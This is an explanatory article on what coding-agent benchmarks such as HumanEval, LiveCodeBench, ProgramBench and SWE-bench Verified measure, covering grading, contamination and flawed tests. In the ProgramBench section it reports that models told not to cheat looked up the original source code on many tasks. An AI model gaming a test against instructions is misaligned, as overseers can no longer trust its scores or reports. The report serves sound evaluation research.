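# What coding-agent benchmarks measure: standalone programming, repository repair and code review

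## What a coding benchmark asks and how it scores the answer

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks and a method for scoring the answers. Researchers and AI companies use benchmarks to compare language models and, increasingly, coding agents, which are language models that can read files, edit them and run commands to complete a programming task. The three main kinds of task are writing a small self-contained program, repairing a fault in a large existing project, and reviewing someone else's change.

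Popular coding benchmarks "measure something narrower than what their names suggest", the software developer Atharva Raykar concluded after examining them one at a time in *What are popular AI coding benchmarks actually measuring?* People often quote a score on any one of them as evidence of "coding ability". SWE-bench Verified, a repair benchmark, became a standard entry in announcements of new models, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

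The gap matters more now that agents check other agents' code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million changes that agents had proposed to public projects and found an AI review on 8.8% of them. The number of these AI-reviewed changes per quarter rose from about a hundred at the start of 2025 to roughly 80,000 by that summer. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that in popular projects, agents were the only recorded reviewers for 59% of the agent-written changes with a recorded review, though a person may well have looked at some of those without commenting.

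### How a change gets into a project

A software project keeps its code in a repository, which holds all the project's files and the history of every revision. Many of these benchmarks draw their material from GitHub, a site that hosts repositories. When users find a fault or want a new feature, they open an issue, a written report with a discussion thread. A programmer who takes up the issue writes a patch, a set of edits to the existing code. A diff shows the patch with the added and removed lines marked. The programmer submits the patch with a description as a pull request, and a maintainer (a person who decides what goes into the project) either merges it into the official code or rejects it.

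Most serious projects apply two checks before merging a change. One is automated testing. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. *Testing Overview*, Adam Bender's chapter in Google's book on software engineering, gives the example of a calculator that has to subtract 5 from 2. The test passes if the answer is −3. Hundreds or thousands of tests make up a test suite, which programmers can run again after every change. A suite checks only the inputs that someone thought to include.

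The other check is code review, in which someone other than the author reads the change. In the process Google describes for its own engineers, reviewers read the diff and post comments, the author revises, and this repeats until a reviewer approves. Reviewers look for bugs, but Google attaches more importance to whether other engineers will understand the change and whether it will still make sense as the code grows. An engineer responsible for that part of the code might ask a question that no test suite can answer, such as "Will this code be easy or difficult to maintain?"

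A coding agent can write a pull request or review one. Its language model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, instructions and limits. The scaffold opens the files and runs the commands that the model specifies, then returns the results. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and the scaffold together. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes this as "evaluating the harness and the model working together", where "harness" means the scaffold. Changing the scaffold can have a large effect on the score. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) cites results in which GPT-4o solved 23% of the tasks with one scaffold and 33.2% with another.

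### One bug, set as three tasks

In an invented example, an address-book program has a function (a named piece of code that takes an input and returns a result) called `parse_date`. It turns typed text such as "2026-03-05" into a date that the program can calculate with. Given empty text, the function crashes the whole program. This small bug can be the basis for a standalone programming task, a repository repair task or a code review task.

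| Task | What the agent receives | What it returns | What the grader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone programming | A full specification: "Write `parse_date`. It takes text in the form YYYY-MM-DD and returns a date. For empty text, return 'no date'." | One function | Whether the function gives the right result for each input on a list, including the empty one |
| Repository repair | The whole project as it stood before the fix, and a user's complaint: "It dies when I import my contacts." | A patch | Whether the import now works with a blank date, and whether everything else that worked still does |
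| Code review | A colleague's pull request: the diff, its description and usually the rest of the project | Comments, or approval without any | Whether the comments match problems that people have found in the change, or whether the author acted on them |

In the standalone version, whoever wrote the specification has already found the awkward case and decided how to handle it, so the agent only has to implement that decision.

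The complaint in the repair version never mentions dates. The agent has to reproduce the crash, trace it through perhaps thousands of files to `parse_date`, and work out what the rest of the program does with a contact who has no birthday. In the real repair tasks that Brand and Denain describe, the agent likewise gets the old repository and the issue text, while the benchmark's builders withhold the human-written fix and the tests that came with it.

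For the review version, suppose the colleague's patch makes `parse_date` return today's date when the text is empty. The import now finishes without crashing, but it records today as the date of birth for every contact without a recorded birthday. The reviewer has to notice this without a crash or a user complaint as a clue. If the patch instead returned "no date", handled it properly everywhere else and included a test, the reviewer should approve it without further comment.

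### Scoring code by running it

The grader decides whether an answer counts as right. It can be a set of tests, a written rubric, a person or another model. For `parse_date`, it could be a ten-line script that passes in empty text and checks that the function returns "no date". Both writing tasks are usually graded with tests like this, and these are usually hidden tests, which the agent does not see. An agent that could see them might write a `parse_date` that works only for the five dates in the tests.

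OpenAI explains that repair benchmarks need two groups of hidden tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass after the fix. In this example, it is a test that imports a contact with a blank birthday. The second group passes on the old code and should still pass after the fix, so that an agent cannot pass by fixing the crash in a way that breaks the handling of ordinary dates.

Tests take little effort to run and, if well built, give the same verdict each time. But they can pass bad patches and fail good ones. A test that checks only whether the import finishes will pass the patch that records everyone's birth date as today. A test that accepts only one representation of "no date" will fail an agent that chose another sensible one, even though the user's complaint didn't specify which to use. Anthropic describes a case where failing correct answers lowered a score. Its model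 Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing research results. The grader marked "96.12" as wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…", and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed these problems and used a less restrictive scaffold, the same model scored 95%.

Contamination can make a score misleading even when the grader works perfectly. A benchmark is contaminated when its problems or solutions were in the model's training data. If the address-book project published its fix for `parse_date` years ago and the model was trained on that page, the model may recall the patch. The patch is correct and passes the tests, but this doesn't show whether the model could have found the bug itself. OpenAI compares this to giving students the questions and answers before an exam.

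### Scoring a review

A patch can be tested by running it, but Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) write in *CodeReviewBench* that "a review comment has no such test". A review is a list of comments in ordinary language, and only some of them can be checked by running code. "Blank birthdays become today's date" could easily be turned into a test, but "This variable name will confuse people" could not. "Do we want to accept blank dates at all?" makes no claim, yet it may be the most useful of the three. Tufano (2026) points out in *Code Review is a Conversation* that several different comments on a change can be equally valid, and that the best of them may look nothing like the original human reviewer's. In *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*, Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found only limited use of graders that run code among the 104 papers they covered.

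Most graders instead calculate recall and precision. Recall is the share of the real problems that the reviewer reports, and precision is the share of the reviewer's reports that are real problems. Suppose the colleague's patch has two faults. It turns blank text into today's date, and the program still crashes when the text is a single space. A reviewer posts five comments. One identifies the first fault and the other four are mistaken, so recall is 1/2 and precision is 1/5. A second reviewer who posts only the correct comment has the same recall but a precision of 1.

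Neither number is safe alone. Zhang and colleagues note that precision by itself rewards silence and recall by itself rewards verbosity, so they combine the two in the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The first reviewer gets 0.29 and the second 0.67.

These calculations assume a complete list of the real problems, and there is little reason to think anyone has one. Suppose the benchmark's list for the patch contains only the birthday fault. A reviewer who reports both faults gets a precision of 50%, even though the review is perfect. Zhang and colleagues, who include employees of two companies that sell review tools, found that lists for real code were incomplete too. People went through the same 50 pull requests several times, and each pass turned up real issues that the previous one had missed, with no sign that the list was nearing completion.

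Zhang and colleagues count a review comment as useful if the pull request's author changes the code in response. This gives them hundreds of thousands of examples, but a busy author may ignore a good comment. In more than half of about 518,000 merged pull requests reviewed by a bot, no human activity followed the bot's review. Zhang and colleagues leave these cases out of their scores because they can't tell whether the comments were useless or unread. When they compared this method with an expert list across 11 tools, the two ranked the tools fairly similarly on precision (a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 would be the same order) but not on F1, which combines precision and recall. A recall figure is therefore relative to the list used to calculate it.

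When a reviewer makes no comments on a correct patch, precision and recall are both undefined. There are no reports and no problems to find, so each works out to zero divided by zero. Reviewers can instead be scored on their false alarm rate, the share of correct changes they wrongly flag or reject. If ten colleagues submit ten sound fixes for `parse_date` and the reviewer objects to three, the rate is 30%. A benchmark can measure this only if it includes sound changes. If every patch were faulty, a reviewer that objected to everything would get perfect recall. Anthropic's guide says more generally that a benchmark should include both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't, and Tufano argues that knowing when to stay silent is a skill reviewers need.

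Most of a reviewer's objections can be mistaken even when its false alarm rate sounds tolerable. If 10 of 100 patches are faulty, and a reviewer objects to 9 of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones, then 18 of its 27 objections are mistaken. A maintainer who finds that two objections in three are groundless will probably stop reading them carefully.

### From the score to the ability

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, separates four things that are often confused: the ability of interest, the task that stands in for it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim that people make from the result. For the invented bug, the ability might be repairing software, the task is the user's complaint about the import, the metric is whether the hidden tests pass, and the claim is what someone then writes about the result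 in a product announcement.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For example, if a specification states how `parse_date` should handle empty input, a correct solution is good evidence that the agent can follow a specification but rather poor evidence that it would have considered empty input unprompted. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark.

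Raykar suggests reading scores literally. An agent that scores 25% on a repair benchmark has produced patches that pass the tests for a quarter of a particular set of well-described issues. The score doesn't measure whether those patches are secure or easy to maintain. It also doesn't measure whether the agent would have noticed that the colleague's patch listed half the people in the address book as newborns.

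## Standalone problems: HumanEval and LiveCodeBench

The standalone `parse_date` task, with its full specification and short list of inputs, closely resembles a problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems. OpenAI released HumanEval in 2021 to measure Codex, a language model it had trained on public code from GitHub. HumanEval became the main benchmark for code-writing models, and the later benchmarks in this section were largely created to address its faults.

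### How HumanEval grades a function

Each HumanEval problem gives the model a function signature (the line that names the function and its inputs) and a short description, usually with examples. The model writes the rest. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes one problem that requires adding up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12, because Python counts positions from zero, which puts 5 and 7 at even positions. The largest Codex model solved this problem on 17% of its attempts. Its success rate was 90% on a problem that only required adding 1 to every number in a list, and 0.5% on one that required undoing a simple letter-shuffling code.

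The grader runs the finished function on the problem's tests, of which there are 7.7 on average, and the function has to pass them all. Chen and colleagues preferred this to comparing the program's text with a reference solution, since programs that look different can do the same thing. When they tried a standard measure of text similarity, wrong programs often scored higher than right ones.

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. HumanEval scores therefore use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. To estimate it for a problem, researchers generate n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the number c that pass. Then

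pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all wrong. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

If a model makes five attempts at `parse_date` and two pass, then n = 5 and c = 2. For k = 2, there are C(5, 2) = 10 possible pairs of attempts, and C(3, 2) = 3 of them contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. Pass@1 is the share that passed, 0.4. Calculating pass@2 as 1 − (1 − 0.4)² = 0.64 gives too low a figure on average, because treating 0.4 as the chance of success on each try in effect allows the same attempt to be picked twice. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per problem.

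The choice of k greatly affects the score. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. The higher figure is useful only to someone who can tell which of the hundred programs is right. Chen and colleagues tested this with Codex-S, a version with extra training on correct standalone functions. At least one of its 100 attempts passed for 77.5% of the problems, but only 44.5% were solved when they submitted the attempt the model had given the highest average probability. For about a third of the problems, then, Codex-S had written a correct program that this method failed to pick out. The method is crude, but the result is an early sign that a model can write a correct program and still fail to recognise it.

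### Thin tests

With so few tests, an incorrect program can pass because no test triggers its error. ChatGPT wrote such a program for a HumanEval problem that asks for the elements two lists share, in sorted order. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, traced the error to the last line, which converts the sorted list to a set, a Python structure that doesn't preserve order. The elements happened to come out sorted on HumanEval's inputs, so the program passed, but it failed when both lists were 6, 8, 1.

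Liu and colleagues built a tool called EvalPlus to find such inputs automatically. ChatGPT generates about 30 inputs for each problem from the reference solution. The tool then makes about a thousand variations on them, such as by adding 1 to a number or deleting an item from a list. It runs both the reference solution and the model's program on every input and compares the results, so nobody has to write down the expected answers. For 83 of the problems, the researchers also specified which inputs are valid, so that a program wouldn't fail on a case outside the problem's scope.

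This raised the average from 9.6 tests per problem, by the paper's count, to 764. GPT-4's pass@1 fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, went from slightly behind ChatGPT, at 71.3%, to ahead of it, at 67.1%. These 2023 scores are now only of historical interest, but they show that too few tests can distort comparisons between models as well as inflate every score.

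The choice of tests mattered more than their number. A selection of about 16 tests per problem lowered GPT-4's score to 78.0%, nearly as low as the full set did. The most useful tests to include were those that had already caught other models' mistakes.

EvalPlus also exposed errors in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions, 11% of the total. One solution, which checks whether a date is valid, rejects every date on the 31st of a month because it is missing a pair of brackets. None of HumanEval's own tests revealed this error.

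### Problems newer than the model

Better tests can't correct for contamination. Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to so many existing ones, but once HumanEval was public, its problems could end up in training data too. To address this, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 511 problems for *LiveCodeBench* from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, which hold regular programming contests, and recorded the date of each contest. A model's score counts only the problems that appeared after its training cut-off, the date its training data ends.

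The dates also made contamination visible. A 33-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4o's results on LeetCode problems also dropped after its cut-off, which came a few months later. Most other models didn't do worse at the same time, as they should have if the autumn problems had been harder. Results on AtCoder problems stayed fairly steady, which suggests that the contamination came mainly from LeetCode.

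Some models had probably also adapted too closely to HumanEval's style of problem. DeepSeek's smallest chat model scored 59.8% on the EvalPlus version of HumanEval but 26.3% on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. Although LiveCodeBench is harder overall, many other models scored about the same on these two sets of problems. The models that scored lower on the LiveCodeBench set were mostly open models with additional training on coding exercises, and Jain and colleagues suspect that those exercises were too similar.

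A date filter ensures that the model has not seen the exact problem, provided the cut-off is accurate, but a new contest problem may still need only a familiar technique. Filtering also shrinks the test. After Jain and colleagues removed everything from before September 2023, 349 problems remained, and they estimated that chance alone could shift a score by 1 to 1.5 percentage points. There are even fewer usable problems for a newer model. Two LiveCodeBench scores are comparable only if they cover problems from the same period.

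### Four tasks from the same problems

Jain and colleagues also used their contest problems to separate several abilities that HumanEval had left mixed together or untested. Besides writing a program, models did three other tasks:

- In self-repair, the model receives its own failed program with the error message or a test that it failed, and has one chance to fix it.
- In code execution, the model receives a short, correct program and an input, and has to work out the output without running anything.
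- In test-output prediction, there is no program. The model receives the problem statement and an input, and has to say what a correct program would return.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models in 2024. For code execution, it uses the results in which models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

| Model | Writing code | After self-repair | Test-output prediction | Code execution |
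|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.9 | 49.1 | 68.9 | 91.0 |
| GPT-4 | 33.9 | 35.6 | 52.9 | 64.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 32.8 | 37.8 | 58.7 | 80.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 25.0 | 28.9 | 34.1 | 39.4 |
| Mistral Large | 24.0 | 30.1 | 46.5 | 54.4 |

GPT-4o leads on every task, but the ranking below it varies by task. GPT-4 was slightly better than Claude 3 Opus at writing code but 15 points worse at following what a program does. Claude 3 Sonnet and Mistral Large were almost level at writing code, but Mistral Large was 12 points better at predicting test outputs.

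Across all the models, scores on any two tasks still had a correlation of at least 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. This is not surprising, because the models ranged from very small to the best of their day, and the large ones did better at nearly everything. Despite the high correlation, two models of similar strength can rank in a different order on different tasks, and people choosing between models are usually comparing similar ones.

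The highest correlation, 0.98 between writing and self-repair, is partly due to the scoring, because the self-repair score includes every problem that the model solved at the first attempt. Of the problems they failed at first, GPT-4 repaired roughly 3%, Claude 3 Opus 7% and GPT-4o 12%.

The code execution results depended heavily on the instructions. When models had to answer immediately, GPT-4 scored 44.3%, GPT-4o 39.1% and Claude 3 Opus 36.5%. Some of the apparent difference in ability therefore comes from how much each model gains from reasoning at length.

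### Contests in 2025 and 2026

According to *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the leading models were close to perfect on HumanEval by mid-2025. The paper introduces a much harder successor to LiveCodeBench, with 584 problems from Codeforces and international student contests. The researchers collected each problem during the live contest, before solutions or discussions appeared online, and former medallists labelled the skills it required.

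The benchmark sorts problems by their Codeforces ratings. Codeforces rates contestants on the same scale, and a contestant has an even chance of solving a problem with the same rating as theirs. Problems rated up to 2000 count as easy, those up to 3000 as medium and the rest as hard. More than 99.9% of participants fail to solve the hard ones. In June 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 83.1% of the easy problems and 53.5% of the medium ones, and no model solved any of the hard ones.

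The medallists also compared 125 failed programs by a slightly weaker model, o3-mini, with 125 by people of similar rating. The model made fewer coding mistakes but more errors in the underlying idea. Models in general did well on problems where a standard technique applied and poorly where the solution depended on an unexpected observation. They also did poorly on problems with many separate cases, often because they missed an edge case. Some of their programs failed even on the sample inputs in the problem statement.

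That zero on hard problems no longer reflects how well AI systems perform in programming contests. In August 2026, a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron model specialised for contests outscored every human contestant at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly contest for secondary-school students. It worked under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the contestants. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that it scored 535.4 points out of 600. A gold medal required 361.12. The best human score was 498.27, by Xu Qiwen, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026).

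Ginsburg's team trained the model on 22,000 selected contest problems and added a procedure that repeatedly generates different solutions, evaluates them and improves them during the contest. On the 2025 olympiad problems, training raised a smaller version of the model from 130 points to 291, and the procedure raised it to 468, above that year's gold threshold of 438.3. The procedure therefore accounted for over half of the gain. The result is strong evidence about solving olympiad problems but weaker evidence about other programming, because both the training and the procedure were designed for contests.

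### ProgramBench: rebuilding a whole program

Contest solutions are short, but other standalone tasks can require much larger programs. In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), an agent receives a working program and its user documentation, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks come from open-source projects, including the video converter FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the interpreter for the PHP language. The median project has 8,635 lines of code, and the largest has 2.7 million.

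To build a task, an agent first turns the project's source code into an executable. Next, an agent with access to the source code, existing tests and documentation runs the program on many inputs and records what it prints and which files it creates. These observations become the hidden tests. The pipeline discards any test that the original program fails or that a dummy program passes. Finally, it puts the executable and documentation into a sealed environment without the source code. File permissions allow the agent being tested to run the executable but not to read it.

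The agent has up to six hours and 1,000 steps, and can use any programming language. It has no internet access because models can use it to cheat. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues allowed internet access but told the models not to cheat, and a panel of nine AI judges flagged three of the four models for cheating on 20% to 36% of the tasks. In most of these runs, the model had looked up the original source code.

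The tasks have 248,853 tests in total, with a median of 770 per task. A task counts as resolved only if the new program passes every test for that task. A program with a 99% chance of passing each of 770 independent tests would pass them all less than once in 2,000 tries. Because the standard is so strict, Yang and colleagues also report tasks that are "almost" resolved, with at least 95% of tests passed. They are wary of reading too much into partial scores, because a single failed test can reflect a fundamental flaw.

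None of the nine models tested in May 2026 resolved any task. Claude Opus 4.7 almost resolved 3.0% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 2.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 1.6%, while the rate was zero for the other six, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Stronger models have come out since. Time limits explain few of the failures, as the agents ended 98.1% of their runs by submitting their work. In 39.5% of its runs, GPT 5.4 never changed a file after creating it, even though the agents had access to the original program throughout and could have compared its output with their own on any input.

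The task is longer than HumanEval's, and the agent also has to discover the specification by experimenting with the executable, which contains it in full. To learn what an address book does with a blank birthday, for example, the agent has to think of entering one. Four models that Yang and colleagues examined closely spent 23% to 34% of their actions probing the original program.

Yang and colleagues call ProgramBench a test of software design as well as implementation, because the agent chooses the language, the files and the structure. The tests, however, check only behaviour. Among solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median program had three code files where the original had 15, and its functions were fewer and longer. A maintainer might well object to that structure, but it lowers the agent's score only if it also leads to wrong output. Programs that are slow or use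 too much memory can also pass.

Contamination is harder to assess here because the original projects are all public. Yang and colleagues tried to make memorised code less useful by requiring a different programming language from the original. Scores fell for two Claude models, rose for all three GPT models and hardly changed for the rest, so it remains unclear whether contamination affects the results. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a separate set of 50 tasks with the same design, adds checks for duplicated or unfair tests and for loopholes. Vetto argues that even a model that has seen a program's source code may be unable to recover it from the program's behaviour alone.

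### What a complete specification leaves out

A high score on HumanEval or LiveCodeBench shows that a model can turn a complete specification into code that behaves correctly, at least on the inputs that the tests cover. Olympiad-level problems also require devising an algorithm that very few people would find, and models can now do this better than the best young contestants. In ProgramBench, the model must first work out the specification from an existing program that implements it.

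In all of these tasks, the agent writes code from scratch. It doesn't have to find a faulty function among thousands of files, as it does in SWE-bench, or follow a project's existing conventions. A solution to a contest problem can therefore pass even if it uses variable names that a project would reject.

These problems also lack unstated requirements, partly by design. Contest organisers have experts test the problems before the contest. Jain and colleagues also left out problems with more than one correct answer, because a simple comparison of outputs can't grade them. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it removes the kind of choice that the address-book complaint left to the programmer.

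These scores also don't show whether a model can judge someone else's program, although contest solutions can also be used to test reviewers. Self-repair comes closest, but the model receives an error message or a failed test along with the code, so it starts with evidence that the program is wrong, unlike the reviewer of the birthday patch.

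## Repairing a repository: SWE-bench Verified

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of 2,294 repair tasks from 12 popular Python projects. AI companies usually reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 because many of the original tasks were unfair. OpenAI stopped reporting these scores in February 2026, after an audit showed that many of the hardest remaining tasks were unfair too and that models had seen some of the answers.

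### From a merged pull request to a task

Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. Programmers who fix a bug often add a test for it, so a pull request that changed the test files probably included a way to check the fix.

The researchers then took each project as it stood before the pull request, added the new tests without the fix, and recorded which tests passed. After adding the fix, they ran the same tests again. They kept the task only if the project installed and ran, and at least one test went from failing to passing.

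This procedure sorts the hidden tests into two groups. Fail-to-pass tests check whether the patch fixes the issue, and pass-to-pass tests check whether it breaks functionality that already worked. An agent's patch resolves the task only if every test in both groups passes.

The average issue is 195 words long, and the average project has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, not counting tests. The reference patch (the human-written fix) changes 33 lines on average, usually in one or two files. The median task has 51 tests for existing behaviour, but 60% of tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, which checks whether the issue is fixed.

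The first models to attempt SWE-bench read project files picked out by a keyword search and wrote a patch without running anything, rather than working as agents. Claude 2 did best in the original experiments, resolving 1.96% of the tasks. The search often found none of the files that needed changing, but even when Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the human programmer had changed, it resolved only 4.8% of the tasks.

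### How OpenAI chose the 500 tasks

SWE-bench grades every possible fix using tests that a programmer wrote with one particular fix in mind. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had noticed that a function accepted a setting called `copy` but ignored it. An agent might reasonably make the setting work, but the fail-to-pass test passes only if the program warns that `copy` is unused and will be removed in a later version. The warning must also match wording that the programmers agreed on in the pull request discussion, which the agent can't see.

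To remove tasks like this, OpenAI had 93 developers experienced in Python review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks, with three developers independently reviewing each task. They rated two possible faults from 0 to 3: whether the issue left too much unspecified, and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. They also estimated how long the fix would take an engineer and reported any other serious problem. OpenAI removed a task if any reviewer rated either fault 2 or 3 or reported another serious problem.

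The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks in total, which left about 540. From these it chose 500, keeping as many as possible of the tasks that would take over an hour and picking the rest at random.

GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 16% on the full benchmark. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, which explains some of the increase. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as we would expect if unfair tasks had lowered scores on the full benchmark.

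### What the tasks demand

Most of the 500 tasks are small. Brand and Denain report that the reviewers estimated 39% would take an engineer who knows the project less than 15 minutes, and another 52% up to an hour. The reference patches in these two groups change 5 and 14 lines on average. Another 8% would take one to four hours, and their reference patches change 50 lines on average. Only three tasks would take longer.

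The time estimates may be too low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had engineers work on four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, and the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the estimates for the whole benchmark, and Brand and Denain note that METR didn't specify how well the engineers knew the projects.

An Amazon analysis cited by Brand and Denain classed 87% of the tasks as bug fixes and 9% as new features. This is partly because each task needs a clear issue and a test that fails before the change and passes after it, and small bugs meet those conditions more often than large redesigns do. Some issues also suggest a fix. Other researchers have criticised this as leaking the solution, but Brand and Denain point out that real bug reports often do the same. Both points seem right, since these tasks are realistic, but an agent that follows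 a correct suggestion hasn't had to diagnose the fault.

The tasks also come from a narrow range of software. Nearly half are from Django, a framework for building websites, and five projects account for over 80%. Half the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Models have probably seen a lot of this code in training, so a high score is weaker evidence of how well an agent would do on a company's private code or in a language other than Python.

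### Tests that are too strict

Tests that are too strict lower scores by rejecting correct patches, and tests that are too weak raise scores by accepting wrong ones. In 2024, OpenAI's reviewers looked mainly for tests that were too strict, but they missed many of them.

By February 2026 the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its reasoning model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

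The engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. As shares of the 138, the flaws were:

- Narrow tests, in 35.5%. These required specific implementation details and so rejected many solutions that worked.
- Wide tests, in 18.8%. These checked for behaviour that the task description didn't mention.
- Various other problems, in 5.1%.

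The task pylint-4551 has narrow tests. Pylint checks Python code and includes a program, pyreverse, that draws diagrams of a project's structure. A user filed an issue complaining that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable should hold. The user wanted the diagram to show that a variable `a` was a string. The human programmer's solution added a helper function, `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent could make pyreverse draw the diagram exactly as the user wanted and still fail, because without a function of that name the test file crashes before it checks any diagram.

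The task sympy-18199 has wide tests. It concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function in the symbolic mathematics library SymPy that finds whole numbers x for which xⁿ and a given number a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If a is a multiple of p, then x = 0 is a solution, but the function omitted it, for example when a was 17 × 17, n was 5 and p was 17. The task description covers only this fault. The original pull request also fixed two other issues, and its tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

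The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 audited tasks. That is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. OpenAI chose the 138 because o3 had trouble with them, so they are more likely to include tasks with unfair tests. The engineers didn't audit the other 362. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests accept at least one solution and are less likely to be too strict, though they could still be too weak.

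Even 16.4% is well above Brand and Denain's earlier estimate, from 2025, that 5% to 10% of tasks were faulty. They manually checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve, and judged 14 of the 40 invalid. OpenAI audited more tasks and had more people look at each one.

### Fixes that models remember

GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. One was django-14725, whose tests require a new parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model filled this gap using knowledge of a later change to Django. Its written reasoning mentions that Django added `edit_only` around version 4.1, before deciding to implement it.

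Strict tests and contamination therefore make each other worse. If a test depends on an arbitrary name, a model trained on the fix can supply the name, while an equally capable model that wasn't trained on it will probably fail.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the issue, the reference patch and the tests, and it had 15 turns to draw out memorized details from the other model, with the option to change its approach after each answer. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each answer contained. For answers with strong signs of contamination, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not given too much away.

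All three models reproduced the reference patch or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix to Django's username rules from only the task's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that a programmer changed in the astronomy library Astropy, and quoted a deleted comment word for word. After seeing part of an issue's title, GPT-5.2 gave the exact condition that the human fix added to Django's login code.

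OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so the probe doesn't show how many points contamination adds to a score. A model might also reveal something under persistent questioning that it wouldn't use when solving the task normally. The `edit_only` case is more direct evidence, because the model used its memory of the task during an ordinary attempt. After the audit, OpenAI recommended the newer benchmark SWE-bench Pro. However, its later article *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are also broken.

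### Tests that are too weak

The audit concentrated on correct patches that fail the tests, while *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines wrong patches that pass. The study collected 877 patches that had passed the hidden tests of SWE-bench Verified. They came from CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands, three systems that had solved between 53% and 62% of the tasks.

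SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a patch can pass even if it breaks another part of the project. Wang and colleagues first ran all the project's tests on each patch, ignoring failures that concerned only coding style. They found that 7.8% of the patches failed a test that the reference patch passed. Counting these as failures lowered the three systems' scores by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

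Even a project's full test suite misses some errors, so the researchers also built PatchDiff, a tool that writes new tests. It compares an agent's patch with the reference patch and identifies functions that the patches change or that depend on the changed code. It then gives both patches to a language model and asks for a test that passes with one and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each successful test 20 times with each patch, to remove tests whose results vary by chance. It found that 260 patches, or 29.6%, behaved differently from the reference patch.

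A patch can behave differently from the reference and still be correct, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 certainly correct. They couldn't decide on the other 51 because the issue didn't specify what the program should do in the situation the new test covered.

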